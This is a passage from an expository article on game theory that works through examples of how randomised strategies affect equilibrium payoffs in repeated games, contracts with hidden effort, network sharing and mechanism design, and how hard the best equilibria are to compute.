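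If player 2 can punish by choosing Left or Right with equal probability, every reply gives player 1 only 1/2. Patient players can then get as close as they like to a total of 10.5. But Right always gives player 2 a payoff 1 higher than Left, so player 2 will randomise only if choosing Left brings a later reward that exactly makes up the difference. If the reward comes in the next round, it has to be 1/δ, which is 1.11 for δ = 0.9 and 1.05 for δ = 0.95. If player 2's discount factor differs even slightly from the assumed one, player 2 strictly prefers one of the actions.

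### Equilibria that do not depend on exact patience

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study combinations of strategies that stay optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor. They call such a combination a Blackwell equilibrium, after David Blackwell's similar criterion for a single decision maker. When players see all past actions, a player in such an equilibrium can randomise only between actions that give the same payoff in the current round.

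The proof compares two actions that a player mixes between. The difference between their values is a power series in the discount factor δ, and its constant term is the difference between their payoffs in the current round. The player must be indifferent between the actions for every δ in an interval, so the series is zero throughout that interval and all its coefficients are zero. The two actions must therefore give the same payoff in the current round.

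This rules out mixing Left and Right, but player 2 can still mix Left and Centre, which always pay player 2 the same. Choosing Left three-quarters of the time holds player 1 to 3/4. The three punishment values in the table are the same as in an example by Cavounidis and colleagues, and the totals show what they are worth in the game above:

| How player 2 can punish | Player 1's punishment value | Best total with very patient players |
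|---|---|---|
| Pure actions only | 1 | 9 |
| Mixing actions with equal current payoffs | 3/4 | 9.75 |
| Any mixing | 1/2 | 10.5 |

The coin flip in the entry game passes the test because player 2 gets 0 from both actions in every round. The schedule that gives player 1 exactly 1 fails because it is built for one value of δ. A fixed cycle of a, b and b works for every δ above about 0.62, but averages a total of only 14/3. Longer cycles with fewer extra b's come closer to 6 but require more patient players.

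### Detecting defection

Randomising has another use when players can't see each other's actions. In a prisoner's dilemma that Cavounidis and colleagues take from a textbook by Mailath and Samuelson, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other −1. The players see only a public signal, such as a market price. The signal is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one does, and 0.1 if neither does.

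Defecting always gains 1 in the current round. If the partner is sure to cooperate, defecting raises the chance of a bad signal only from 0.1 to 0.2. To deter defection, a bad signal has to reduce each player's payoff in later rounds by 10. Both players have to take this loss because the signal doesn't show who defected. Bad signals occur a tenth of the time even when nobody defects, so the expected loss is 1, and each player is left with 2 − 1 = 1, however patient they are.

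Suppose instead that each player defects now and then. A second defection changes the signal much more than a first one, so a smaller penalty is enough. If each player cooperates with probability p, the penalty must be 1/(0.7 − 0.6p), which leads to these figures per player:

| Probability of cooperating | Payoff in the round when cooperating | Penalty for a bad signal | Expected penalty | Net payoff |
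|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.85 | 7.7 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 6.25 | 0.69 | 1.01 |

The best probability is about 0.95, and the exact net payoff there is (7 − √15)/3, or about 1.04. Randomising raises the best total from 2 to about 2.08. The gain is small because the players detect defection better by defecting themselves.

Cavounidis and colleagues show that this gain disappears without exact knowledge of δ. Without a public coin, and for almost all payoffs and signals, a Blackwell equilibrium in strategies based on public signals can use only pure actions or equilibria of the single round. If the players instead receive private signals that are independent given their actions, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in games such as the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. With pure strategies, a player's own signal carries no information about what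 the other player saw, so they have no reason to start punishing in response to it. Cooperation therefore has to rely on indifference, which again requires the right discount factor.

### Remembering one's own random choices

A strategy is public if it depends only on public signals, and private if it also depends on the player's own past actions. Private strategies can increase the total, but in general only if the players randomise. Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi prove this for two-round games in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (2001). They show that if every signal is possible after every combination of actions, any equilibrium outcome with pure actions in the first round is also possible with public strategies. Players who know what the others did in the first round learn nothing useful by remembering their own action.

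One of their examples amounts to two rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 for a tie. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player chooses each action with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 1. If strategies are public or the players see each other's actions, the only equilibrium is to play this way in both rounds, and the two players' expected payoffs total 4.

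Suppose instead that after the first round, the players learn only that one of the three possible results (a tie, a win for player 1 or a win for player 2) did not happen. If they learn that there was no tie, both repeat their first action, so they cannot tie in the second round. Each player knows their own first action and thinks the other's is equally likely to be either of the remaining two, so repeating their own action is worth 3/2 and any other action is worth at most 1. If they learn instead that a particular player did not win, they shift their actions in an agreed way that also prevents a tie. The second round is therefore worth 3 in total, and the whole game is worth 5. The random choices in the first round serve as private advice for the second, and the players do better with less information about what happened in the first round.

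Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, use private strategies for endless games. Their strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma has two states, and each player's best strategy does not depend on which state the other is in. A strategy of this kind works well with the payoffs and signals above:

- A lenient player cooperates with probability 0.95. After defecting and then seeing a bad signal, the player turns harsh with a fixed probability.
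- A harsh player always defects. After a good signal, the player turns lenient again with a fixed probability.

When a player has cooperated, a bad signal says little about the partner. After the player's own defection, it says a lot, because the partner's defection raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.2 to 0.9. The occasional defection is thus a test that the partner cannot see coming. To cancel the gain of 1 from defecting, turning harsh must cost the partner X on average, where

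0.05 × 0.7 × X = 1,

so X is about 28.6. A partner who cooperates pays this only when a test produces a bad signal anyway, which has probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The expected cost is 2/7, and each player is left with 1.85 − 2/7, or about 1.56.

The return from harsh to lenient likewise makes cooperation and defection equally good for the partner. The strategies form an equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.953. With more patience, the tests can be rarer and the penalties larger. The expected cost remains 2/7, so the total approaches 24/7:

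| Strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | Best or approachable total |
|---|---|
| Public and pure | 2 |
| Public, with randomising | 2.08 |
| Private, with two states | 3.43 |
| Full cooperation, if the players could be trusted | 4 |

With behavioural strategies, a public strategy cannot limit the penalty to rounds with a test, because the public signal does not reveal who was testing. *Equivalence of public mixed-strategies and private behavior strategies* (2002) shows that players lose nothing by being restricted to public strategies if they can use mixed strategies, because remembering the initial draw can then replace remembering actions.

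The two-state strategies always keep both players indifferent, and the probabilities of changing state must fit the exact discount factor. *(Ab)using Indifference* (2026) takes a general criticism of equilibria that rest on indifference and extends it to repeated games with public and private monitoring.

### Infinitely many actions

A finite tree with perfect information always has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium may not exist when players choose from a continuum, such as any number from 0 to 1, and there are chance moves. In 1995, Harris, Reny and Robson constructed a four-stage game that has a randomised subgame-perfect equilibrium but no pure one (reported in Chen, He and colleagues, 2019, *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?*).

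*Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information* (He and Sun, 2020) explains a five-stage game by Luttmer and Mariotti (2003) that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even with randomised strategies. Player 1 chooses a number a₁ from 0 to 1, and player 2 sees it and chooses a₂ from the same range. Chance then draws x uniformly from the interval between −(2 − a₁ − a₂) and 2 − a₁ − a₂. Players 3 and 4 move last, and their best choices give players 1 and 2 the payoffs (2a₁, a₂) if x is negative and (a₁, 2a₂) if x is positive.

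As long as a₁ and a₂ are not both 1, negative and positive draws are equally likely, so players 1 and 2 expect 1.5a₁ and 1.5a₂ and want to choose high numbers. But if both choose 1, the interval shrinks to a point and x is certainly 0. Players 3 and 4 are then indifferent, and however they act in equilibrium, player 1 or player 2 gets at most 1. This leaves someone without a best choice:

- If player 2 would get less than 1.5 when both choose 1, player 2 has no best reply to a₁ = 1, because any number below 1 is worse than a slightly higher one.
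- If player 2 would get 1.5 or more, player 1 would get only 1. Player 1 therefore wants to choose a number just below 1, and again a slightly higher one is always better.

A public coin flip between (2, 1) and (1, 2) when x is 0 would solve the problem. Players 3 and 4 cannot produce the average of 1.5 each with separate random draws. Harris, Reny and Robson had shown that subgame-perfect equilibria exist in games like this if the players see a public random draw at every stage.

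He and Sun found that ordinary chance moves can also replace randomisation by the players. In their version, the interval is slightly wider, so x still varies when players 1 and 2 both choose 1, and players 3 and 4 are indifferent whenever x is close to 0. Players 3 and 4 can then settle on (2, 1) if x is negative and on (1, 2) otherwise. Players 1 and 2 expect 1.5 each and choose 1, and nobody randomises. He and Sun prove that any game with perfect information has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium if payoffs, available actions and the odds of chance moves vary continuously and no chance move gives positive probability to any single outcome. Luttmer and Mariotti's game violates the last condition only when players 1 and 2 both choose 1.

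Two-player zero-sum games do not need this condition, as Chen and colleagues prove from the no-mixing property.

### Memory instead of coins

A player who alternates between two actions has to remember which one comes next. In the repeated entry game, player 2 can toss a coin in every round without any memory. With neither memory nor a coin, player 2 can only choose a every time or b every time. To alternate and punish, player 2 needs three memory states: "a is next", "b is next" and "player 1 has stayed out". Playing a and b in other proportions can take far more states. If player 1 always enters, a deterministic player 2 with a fixed number of memory states eventually repeats a cycle no longer than that number. Choosing a in exactly 37% of rounds therefore takes at least 100 states, while a player with a biased coin needs only one.

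*Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) gives a similar example in which a single player must visit two places infinitely often. Without memory, a deterministic player always leaves the starting point in the same direction and never reaches one of them. One bit of memory lets the player alternate. Tossing a coin also works without memory, but only with probability 1, since the coin could land on the same side forever.

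Kuhn's theorem can also fail when players have limited memory, because in endless games the equivalence of mixed and behavioural strategies can require unlimited memory and a draw from infinitely many pure strategies. *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) studies players with finitely many memory states who can randomise their first state, their actions or their memory updates. Randomising only the first state corresponds to a mixed strategy, and randomising only the actions to a behavioural one. With finite memory, mixed strategies are strictly weaker than behavioural ones. For example, a player who randomises actions needs only one memory state to toss a fair coin in every round, which can produce any sequence of heads and tails, but a player who randomises only the first state can produce only finitely many sequences. Randomising the memory updates together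 with either the first state or the actions is as powerful as randomising all three.

A random first state also gives little protection against an opponent. Suppose player 1 plays matching pennies repeatedly and draws one of 100 deterministic plans before the first round. An opponent who knows the list can pick any plan that fits the play so far and play the best reply to it. Every wrong prediction rules out at least one plan, so the opponent loses at most 99 rounds and wins all the others. If player 1 tosses a fresh coin in every round, the opponent wins half the rounds on average, however long they play.

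## How much payoff can deterministic play lose?

Without restrictions on the payoffs, the loss has no upper limit. In the entry game, the best pure total is 2 and the best randomised total is 1 + M/2, so the ratio between them grows without limit as M increases. The loss is limited in some narrower kinds of game, such as those in which an employer pays a team without seeing who works.

### Losing almost everything

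With M = 10, the totals in the entry game are 2 and 6, so the randomisation gap is 4 as a difference and 3 as a ratio. Both numbers depend on how we measure payoffs. If player 3 got an extra 100 at every end point, nobody would act differently, but the totals would become 102 and 106 and the ratio would fall to about 1.04. If we doubled every payoff, the ratio would stay the same and the difference would double. We therefore need a fixed scale, such as payoffs from 0 to 1, to say how large a loss is.

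Even on that scale, deterministic play can lose almost the whole attainable total. Let b pay player 1 an amount u above 1, instead of 2. Player 2 can then choose a with a probability of up to 1 − 1/u. The best pure total is u, and the best randomised total is

1 + M(1 − 1/u),

where the 1 is player 1's expected payoff and the rest goes to player 3. Now let M = u² and divide every payoff by M, so that the highest total in the tree is 1:

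| u | M before scaling | Best pure total | Best randomised total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.9901 | 0.9801 |

The loss is (1 − 1/u)², which approaches 1 as u grows. When u is large, player 2 can choose a almost every time. M has to grow much faster than u. Otherwise, the best pure equilibrium, which ends at b, would be worth a substantial share of the total.

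The example relies on player 3 having far more at stake than player 1. If we scale each player's payoffs separately, so that everyone's best result is worth 1, then a and b both have a total of 1 and the gap disappears. The gap returns if many players benefit from a. With u = 10 and 20 bystanders who each get 1 from a, the best pure total is 1 and the best randomised total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1.

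Deterministic play can also lose two players almost all of the attainable total if threats must be credible. In the five-move game, the best total is 6 with deterministic play and 2 + H with randomised play, so the share lost is 1 − 6/(2 + H), or 99.4% for H = 1,000. If threats need not be credible, two players who see every move lose nothing by playing deterministically.

### Paying for hidden effort

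*Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2010) studies a setting in which the loss is often small. A principal, such as an employer, has a project that is worth v if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each of n agents either works, at a cost, or shirks. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds. For example, someone who sends data through a network learns whether it arrived, but not how each router handled it.

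The game has two stages. The principal first promises each agent a payment in case of success. The agents then choose simultaneously whether to work. If working costs an agent c and raises the probability of success by Δ, the agent will work only if the payment is at least c/Δ. An agent will randomise only if the payment is exactly c/Δ, where Δ is an average over what the others might do. If several equilibria are possible, the principal chooses among them.

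Babaioff and colleagues define the price of purity as the principal's best payoff when agents may randomise divided by the best payoff when they may not, maximised over v. This ratio counts only the principal's payoff, so it can exceed 1 even where randomising lowers the players' total payoff.

### Two agents who can replace each other

Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, adapt an example from the earlier paper. Two agents can each work on a project at a cost of 1, and success is worth 200. The project always succeeds if both work, succeeds with probability 0.9 if one works, and fails if neither does.

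If both agents are to work for certain, each one's effort raises the probability of success by only 0.1, so each must get 1/0.1 = 10 on success. If each works with probability 0.9 instead, an agent's effort adds 0.1 when the other works and 0.9 when the other shirks. The average is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18,

and a payment of 1/0.18, or about 5.56, is enough.

| | Both always work | Only one works | Each works with probability 0.9 |
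|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1 | 0.9 | 0.972 |
| Payment on success to each agent who may work | 10 | 1.11 | 5.56 |
| Principal's expected payoff | 180 | 179 | 183.6 |
| Agents' combined expected payoff | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 198 | 179 | 192.6 |

Randomising costs the principal 5.6 because success is less likely, but saves 9.2 in payments. A probability of about 0.92 is slightly better still, with a payoff of 183.8. The principal gains because one agent's behaviour has a larger effect on the result when a partner sometimes shirks. Occasional defection helps in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for the same reason.

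The players' total falls from 198 to 192.6, however, because the agents lose more than the principal gains. Once the principal has promised each agent the lower payment of 5.56, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to work for certain. In the remaining pure equilibria, one agent works and the other shirks, for a total of 179, compared with 192.6 in the randomised equilibrium. So randomising raises the best total when this contract is fixed, but lowers it when the principal chooses the contract.

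The randomised equilibrium also requires an exact payment, because the agents are no longer indifferent if it is slightly too high or too low. Babaioff and colleagues add that agents who can plan jointly would abandon this equilibrium. In the example, each agent would get 4.56 instead of 4.5 if both always worked, although either would then get even more by shirking alone.

### Why complementary efforts remove the gain

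If the principal can see who works, the principal gains nothing from randomising. The principal pays each working agent exactly the cost of effort and keeps the whole surplus. With random effort, the expected surplus is an average of the surpluses from deterministic effort, so it cannot exceed the best of them.

Randomising also doesn't help the principal when efforts are complementary, meaning that each agent's effort adds at least as much when more of the others work. Suppose the project always succeeds if both agents work, but with probability only 0.1 if one does. If both always work, each one's effort adds 0.9 and a payment of 1.11 per success is enough. If each works with probability 0.9, the average contribution falls to 0.82, so the payment per success rises to 1.22, and the probability of success drops to 0.828.

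The general proof uses the same comparison. It starts from any randomised equilibrium and changes it so that every agent who sometimes works always works. Each of these agents now contributes at least as much as before on average, so the required payments stay the same or fall, while success becomes more likely.

Efforts are complementary, for example, if each agent has a separate task and the project needs every task to succeed. Babaioff and colleagues prove that only rules of this kind, which require all of some fixed set of tasks to succeed, guarantee that deterministic play loses nothing. Under any other rule, some success probabilities for the individual tasks make the price of purity greater than 1.0233. Such a rule always has two tasks for which, given some outcome of the others, success in either is enough. The agents responsible for those two tasks can then replace each other.

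### How large can the price of purity be?

Babaioff and colleagues prove these upper bounds. In the last four rows, effort costs every agent the same.

| Setting | The price of purity is at most |
|---|---|
| The principal sees who works | 1 |
| Complementary efforts | 1 |
| Two agents | 2 |
| Two agents in identical roles | 3/2 |
| n agents who are in identical roles or whose efforts are substitutes | n |
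| One successful task is enough, and each task succeeds with probability 1 − γ with effort and γ without, for some γ below 1/2 | 2/√3, about 1.155 |

Efforts are substitutes if an agent's effort never adds more when more of the others work. One can prove the bound of n in this case by taking the best randomised equilibrium and keeping only the agent who achieves the most alone. This agent's probability of success is at least 1/n of what all n could achieve together. An agent's effort also adds the most when no one else works, so the principal need not pay this agent more than before. The principal therefore keeps at least 1/n of the original payoff.

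The bound in the last row comes from dividing the probability of success when everyone works by the probability when one agent does. With two agents, this is

(1 − γ²)/(1 − γ + γ²),

which is largest at γ = 2 − √3, or about 0.27. More agents make the maximum smaller.

The gains in the examples are far below these bounds. With γ = 0.09 and v = 348, randomising raises the principal's payoff from 318.3 to 324.3, or 1.9%. The highest ratio that Babaioff and colleagues found in simulations was 1.0233, for two agents whose tasks succeed with probability 0.9 with effort and almost never without it. They conjectured that a single constant could replace n in the bound.

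Dütting and colleagues proved this for substitutes and for a somewhat wider class of projects, even if agents can choose among several kinds of effort or follow a mediator's advice. Their proof gives a constant of 112. It treats payments as shares of the reward, and the constant comes from the case in which no agent gets more than three-quarters:

1. Divide the agents into two groups, each with a combined share of at most 3/4.
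2. Keep the group with the higher expected reward, which is at least half of the total, and pay the other group nothing.
3. Raise the remaining shares by a sixth. This guarantees a pure equilibrium with at least a seventh of the group's former expected reward.
4. The shares now add up to at most 7/8, so the principal keeps at least 1/8 of that reward. The result is at least 1/2 × 1/7 × 1/8 = 1/112 of the original reward.

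No constant is enough if we assume only that two groups of agents never achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves separately. Dütting and colleagues construct an example with 2n workers and two helpers whose effort is free. When all the workers work, half of them add 1 each to the reward and the other half add 2 each, and the helpers' choices determine which half is which. A worker's effort costs 2/(3n), so with deterministic helpers the workers' shares must add up to

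n × 2/(3n) + n × 1/(3n) = 1,

which leaves the principal nothing. If each helper tosses a fair coin, every worker adds 1.5 on average and the shares add up to only 8/9. Evening out the contributions saves money because the required share is inversely proportional to the contribution.

The principal's payoff then grows like √n, while no pure equilibrium gives more than 6.5. For n = 10,000, the randomised equilibrium gives about 22.9, so the ratio is at least 3.5 with 20,002 agents. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues prove in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2026) that the largest possible ratio for such projects grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents.

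With no restriction on how efforts combine, four agents are enough to make the ratio infinite. In another example from Dütting and colleagues, agents 1 and 2 have costs of 1, while agents 3 and 4 can help for free. Without help, agents 1 and 2 produce a reward of 2, and each needs half of it. If one helper joins for certain, the reward rises to about 2.62, but agents 1 and 2 need shares of about 0.38 and 0.62, which again add up to 1. Every other pure equilibrium also gives the principal at most 0. If each helper joins with probability 0.19, the required shares add up to about 0.989, and the principal keeps the rest. This makes the ratio infinite, although the principal gains only about 0.025 out of an expected reward of 2.2.

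### Sharing on a network

Another common measure, the price of stability, compares the best equilibrium with the best result the players could reach if they all followed instructions. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) calculates it with and without randomising. Each player can buy a good, such as a streaming subscription, at a cost c between 0 and 1, and share it with up to k of the people they are linked to. Anyone left without access loses 1. In this game, the price of stability is the total cost in the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, in the network where this ratio is largest.

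For pure equilibria, the price is between k and k + 1/(k + 1), and for randomised ones it is exactly k + 1. With k = 1, the figures are 1 and 2. The randomised figure is higher because it also covers networks that have no pure equilibrium. In any network that has one, allowing randomisation cannot raise the cost of the best equilibrium.

The higher figure comes from a game in which an odd number of players stand in a circle and each can share only with the next. If one player were certain to buy, the next would not buy, the one after that would have to, and so on, but buyers and non-buyers cannot alternate all the way around an odd circle. The only equilibrium is for everyone to buy with probability 1 − c. Each player is then indifferent between buying and waiting, so each has an expected cost of c. With three players the total is 3c, although two buyers could serve everyone for 2c. With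 101 players it is 101c instead of 51c, a ratio of 1.98, and the ratio approaches 2 as the circle grows.

The ratio is at most k + 1, because n players pay at most cn in equilibrium, since anyone can buy for c, and serving them all takes at least n/(k + 1) buyers. The ring has no pure equilibrium, so, as in the card game, there is no pure total to measure a loss against.

For example, when k = 2, the best equilibrium in a family tree can be costly even though randomising doesn't help. Suppose the person at the top can share with two children, and each child can share with two of their own. Nobody can share with the person at the top, so that person buys and shares with both children. The children then have no reason to buy, so all four grandchildren must buy. The total cost is 5c, but it would be only 3c if the children bought and shared with the grandchildren. This is the only equilibrium,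 even with randomised strategies.

### A rule that draws lots

Randomising can also help when someone designs the rules of a game. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, consider an organiser who asks people for their preferences and then picks an outcome by a rule announced in advance. Nobody can pay anyone else. In their example, player 1 is equally likely to be of type A or type B and knows which, while player 2's preferences are common knowledge:

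| Outcome | Player 1, type A | Player 1, type B | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The organiser wants to choose Z for type A and X for type B, for an average total of 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 8 = 6. But type A gets 0 from Z and could get 1 by claiming to be type B. The best deterministic rule therefore keeps X for type B but uses Y for type A, which lowers the average to 5. Any deterministic rule that doesn't use X for type B averages at most 4.

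If the rule instead picks Z for type A with probability q, and Y otherwise, honesty gives type A an expected payoff of 2(1 − q). This has to be at least 1, so q can be at most 1/2, as in the entry game. At q = 1/2, type A's total is 3 and the overall average is 5.5. The lottery recovers half of what the organiser loses by not knowing player 1's type.

### How many strategies does a player need to mix?

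A randomised equilibrium may require exact probabilities for a vast number of pure strategies, but much simpler mixtures give almost the same payoffs. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, prove this for two players who each have n pure strategies and payoffs from 0 to 1. Take any Nash equilibrium, any margin ε above 0, and any whole number

k ≥ 12 ln n/ε².

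Each player can then choose uniformly at random from a list of k strategies, which may include repeats, so that both players' expected payoffs are within ε of the original and neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Applying the theorem to the best equilibrium therefore changes the total payoff by at most 2ε.

The proof fills each list by drawing k times from that player's equilibrium strategy. Against any one strategy of the opponent, the probability that a list's average payoff differs from the true one by more than a given amount falls exponentially with k. The number of strategies to check grows in proportion to n. When k is a large enough multiple of ln n, the probabilities of these errors add up to less than 1, so at least one pair of lists has none of them.

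The formula is of little use for small games. With 1,000 strategies and ε = 0.1, it gives a list length of 8,290, more than the number of strategies. It becomes useful in large game trees. A player with 100 information sets and two actions at each has about 10³⁰ pure strategies, but a list of 83,178 is enough for ε = 0.1. If the list is lengthened to 131,072 entries, 17 coin tosses can select one. *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* extends the idea to n players with m actions each. For any fixed margin, there is an approximate equilibrium in which the number of actions each player mixes grows only in proportion to log m + log n.

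These theorems concern Nash equilibria, so the simpler strategies may rely on threats that are not credible. The loss from deterministic play can also depend on a player acting on a very small difference in payoff. In the scaled entry game with u = 10 and M = 100, where the loss is 0.81, player 1 gets only 0.01 by staying out. If player 1 is willing to overlook that 0.01, player 2 can choose a every time, and the total is 1 without any randomising.

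## How hard is it to find the best equilibrium?

We can solve small trees by hand, but a tree with 1,000 decision points and two actions at each has 2^1,000 combinations of pure strategies, so no computer can try them all. Whether a faster method exists depends on the number of players, what they see and whether they may randomise.

### The threshold problem

Computer scientists usually study the threshold problem, the yes-or-no question of whether a given game has an equilibrium whose total payoff is at least a given number. Answering it for different numbers also locates the best total. If that total lies between 0 and 100, ten answers that each halve the range narrow it down to within 0.1.

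A method is fast, or takes polynomial time, if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. Three classes describe harder problems:

- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check fast.
- The existential theory of the reals, or ∃R, contains the problems that ask whether any real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities.
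- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Each class contains the one before it. A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

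### The easy case

For pure Nash equilibria in trees with perfect information and no chance moves, a fast method works for any number of players:

1. Start at the last decision points and work back, recording every player's punishment value at each point. Where the player moves, this is the highest of that player's values after the available actions. Where someone else moves, it is the lowest.
2. Follow the path to each end point. The end point passes if it gives each player at least their punishment value at every point on the path where they move.
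3. Choose the end point with the highest total among those that pass.

If an end point passes, the players can follow its path and punish anyone who leaves it. If it fails, some player could get more by leaving the path, whatever the others do.

In the five-move game with H = 10, the first step gives these values:

| Move | Who moves | Payoffs from stopping | Player 1's punishment value | Player 2's punishment value |
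|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Player 1 | (0, 1) or (0, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | (4, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Player 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | (2, 10) | 2 | 1 |

Player 1 needs at least 2 at move 1, which rules out (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3). The other three end points pass, because player 2 gets the required payoff of 1 at move 2 from (3, 1) and the required payoff of 2 at move 4 from (4, 2). The best of the three is (2, 10), with a total of 12.

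### Keeping lists instead of single values

If threats must be credible, a punishment must itself be an equilibrium, so we need to track more than one value per player. We can list the end points that pure subgame-perfect equilibria can reach from each decision point. As we work back, we keep an end point if, for each other action, it gives the mover at least as much as the worst end point listed after that action. No list is longer than the number of end points, so this method is also fast for any number of players.

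For two players who may randomise, the algorithm of Littman and colleagues applies the same rule to sets of payoff pairs. Where two actions can give the mover the same payoff, it also adds every mixture of the two results. In the five-move game, the lists and sets are:

| From move | Pure equilibria | Equilibria with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0, 1), (0, 3) | Player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 1 to 3 |
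| 4 | (4, 2), (0, 3) | Player 1 gets 0 to 4 and player 2 gets 2, or player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 2 to 3 |
| 3 | (1, 0), (4, 2) | Player 1 gets 1 to 4 and player 2 gets 2, or player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0 to 2 |
| 2 | (3, 1), (4, 2) | As from move 3, but without payoffs below 1 for player 2, or player 1 gets 1 to 3 and player 2 gets 1 |

At move 1, player 1 compares the payoff of 2 from stopping with the worst payoff from passing. That worst payoff is 3 on the pure list, which rules out (2, 10), but it falls to 1 when randomising is allowed, so (2, 10) stays.

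These sets contain infinitely many payoff pairs, but they consist of points, line segments and rectangles on a grid formed by the end-point payoffs. The computer only has to record which of these pieces belong to each set, and the running time grows no faster than the cube of the number of nodes. In the card game Oh Hell with five cards each, the algorithm took 11 seconds, while finding an arbitrary equilibrium took 2 seconds. Searching for the best deterministic equilibrium took about half as long as the full algorithm. The arbitrary equilibrium fell short of the best total in 41.5% of the five-card hands, so the extra time was often worthwhile.

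### More players and chance moves

Littman and colleagues left open whether a fast method exists for three or more players. Hansen and Sølvsten (2020), in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, ask whether a tree has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a specified amount. They show that deciding this is NP-hard with five players who may randomise, even without chance moves. They also call the problem NP-hard for pure subgame-perfect equilibria, but this looks like a slip, because the lists above solve that case quickly.

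The result also applies to finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Suppose that before the game each player can leave with their specified amount, and that a bystander earns a very large sum if nobody leaves. The highest total is then very large only if some equilibrium of the game gives every player at least their specified amount.

With chance moves, the problem is hard even for two players. In a game tree from Hansen and Sølvsten, chance draws one of several items with equal probability. Player 1 can give the item to player 2 or pass, and after a pass player 2 can give it to player 1 or throw it away. We can add two opening moves, one for each player, in which that player may leave with half the average value of an item while the other gets nothing.

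Suppose the items are worth 3, 5 and 8, so that each player can leave with 8/3. To reach a total of 16/3, both must stay and nobody may throw anything away. Player 1 will pass an item whenever there is any chance of getting it back, so each item has to go to one of the players for certain. Both then stay only if their shares are equal in value, which happens when one player gets the 8 and the other gets the 3 and the 5. If the items are worth 3, 5 and 6, they can't be split equally, so one player leaves at once and the total is 7/3 instead of 14/3.

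Finding the best equilibrium therefore means finding an equal split, which is an NP-complete problem. Sixty items can be divided in about 10¹⁸ ways. Forbidding randomisation doesn't make the problem easier, because the players would not randomise here anyway.

### Hidden moves

For Nash equilibria in two-player games with hidden moves and perfect recall, the threshold problem is NP-complete. We can check a "yes" answer from a list of the actions each player uses, because the remaining conditions are then linear and a computer can solve them quickly.

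With three or more players, each player's payoff depends on products of the others' probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear and may have only irrational solutions. Cheval and colleagues prove that the problem is ∃R-complete when the number of players is not fixed. To show that it is in ∃R, they use one variable for the probability of each action and write the conditions as polynomial inequalities.

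Products of probabilities can also arise with perfect information if the game is a graph in which several routes lead to the same position. Hansen and Sølvsten show that if players must use the same probabilities at a position whichever route led there, deciding whether an equilibrium meets specified payoffs is ∃R-complete with seven players.

### Why correlated equilibrium becomes harder in trees

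In a one-shot game, where all players choose once and at the same time, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium. In a game tree, the order is reversed if the mediator gives each player a whole plan before play:

| | One-shot game, given as a payoff table | Game tree with chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| Best Nash equilibrium, many players | ∃R-complete | ∃R-complete |
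| Best correlated equilibrium, whole plan before play | Fast | PSPACE-hard |
| Best correlated equilibrium, advice move by move | Same as above | NP-complete |

For a one-shot game, we can use one variable for the probability of each cell in the payoff table. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in these variables. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, so each cell's probability must be the product of the probabilities with which the players choose their actions.

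A game tree is much smaller than the payoff table for the same game, because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. The linear method would therefore need an enormous table. By Kuhn's theorem, a Nash equilibrium can be described with one probability for each action, but a mediator's lottery over combinations of whole plans has no such short description in general.

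The proof by Cheval and colleagues contains a game that forces the mediator to use a huge lottery. One player sets n switches to on or off, and there is another player for each switch. Chance selects one of two kinds of check:

- Player i names the setting of an earlier switch without seeing it.
- Player i either declines to bet on switch i or bets on its setting, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong.

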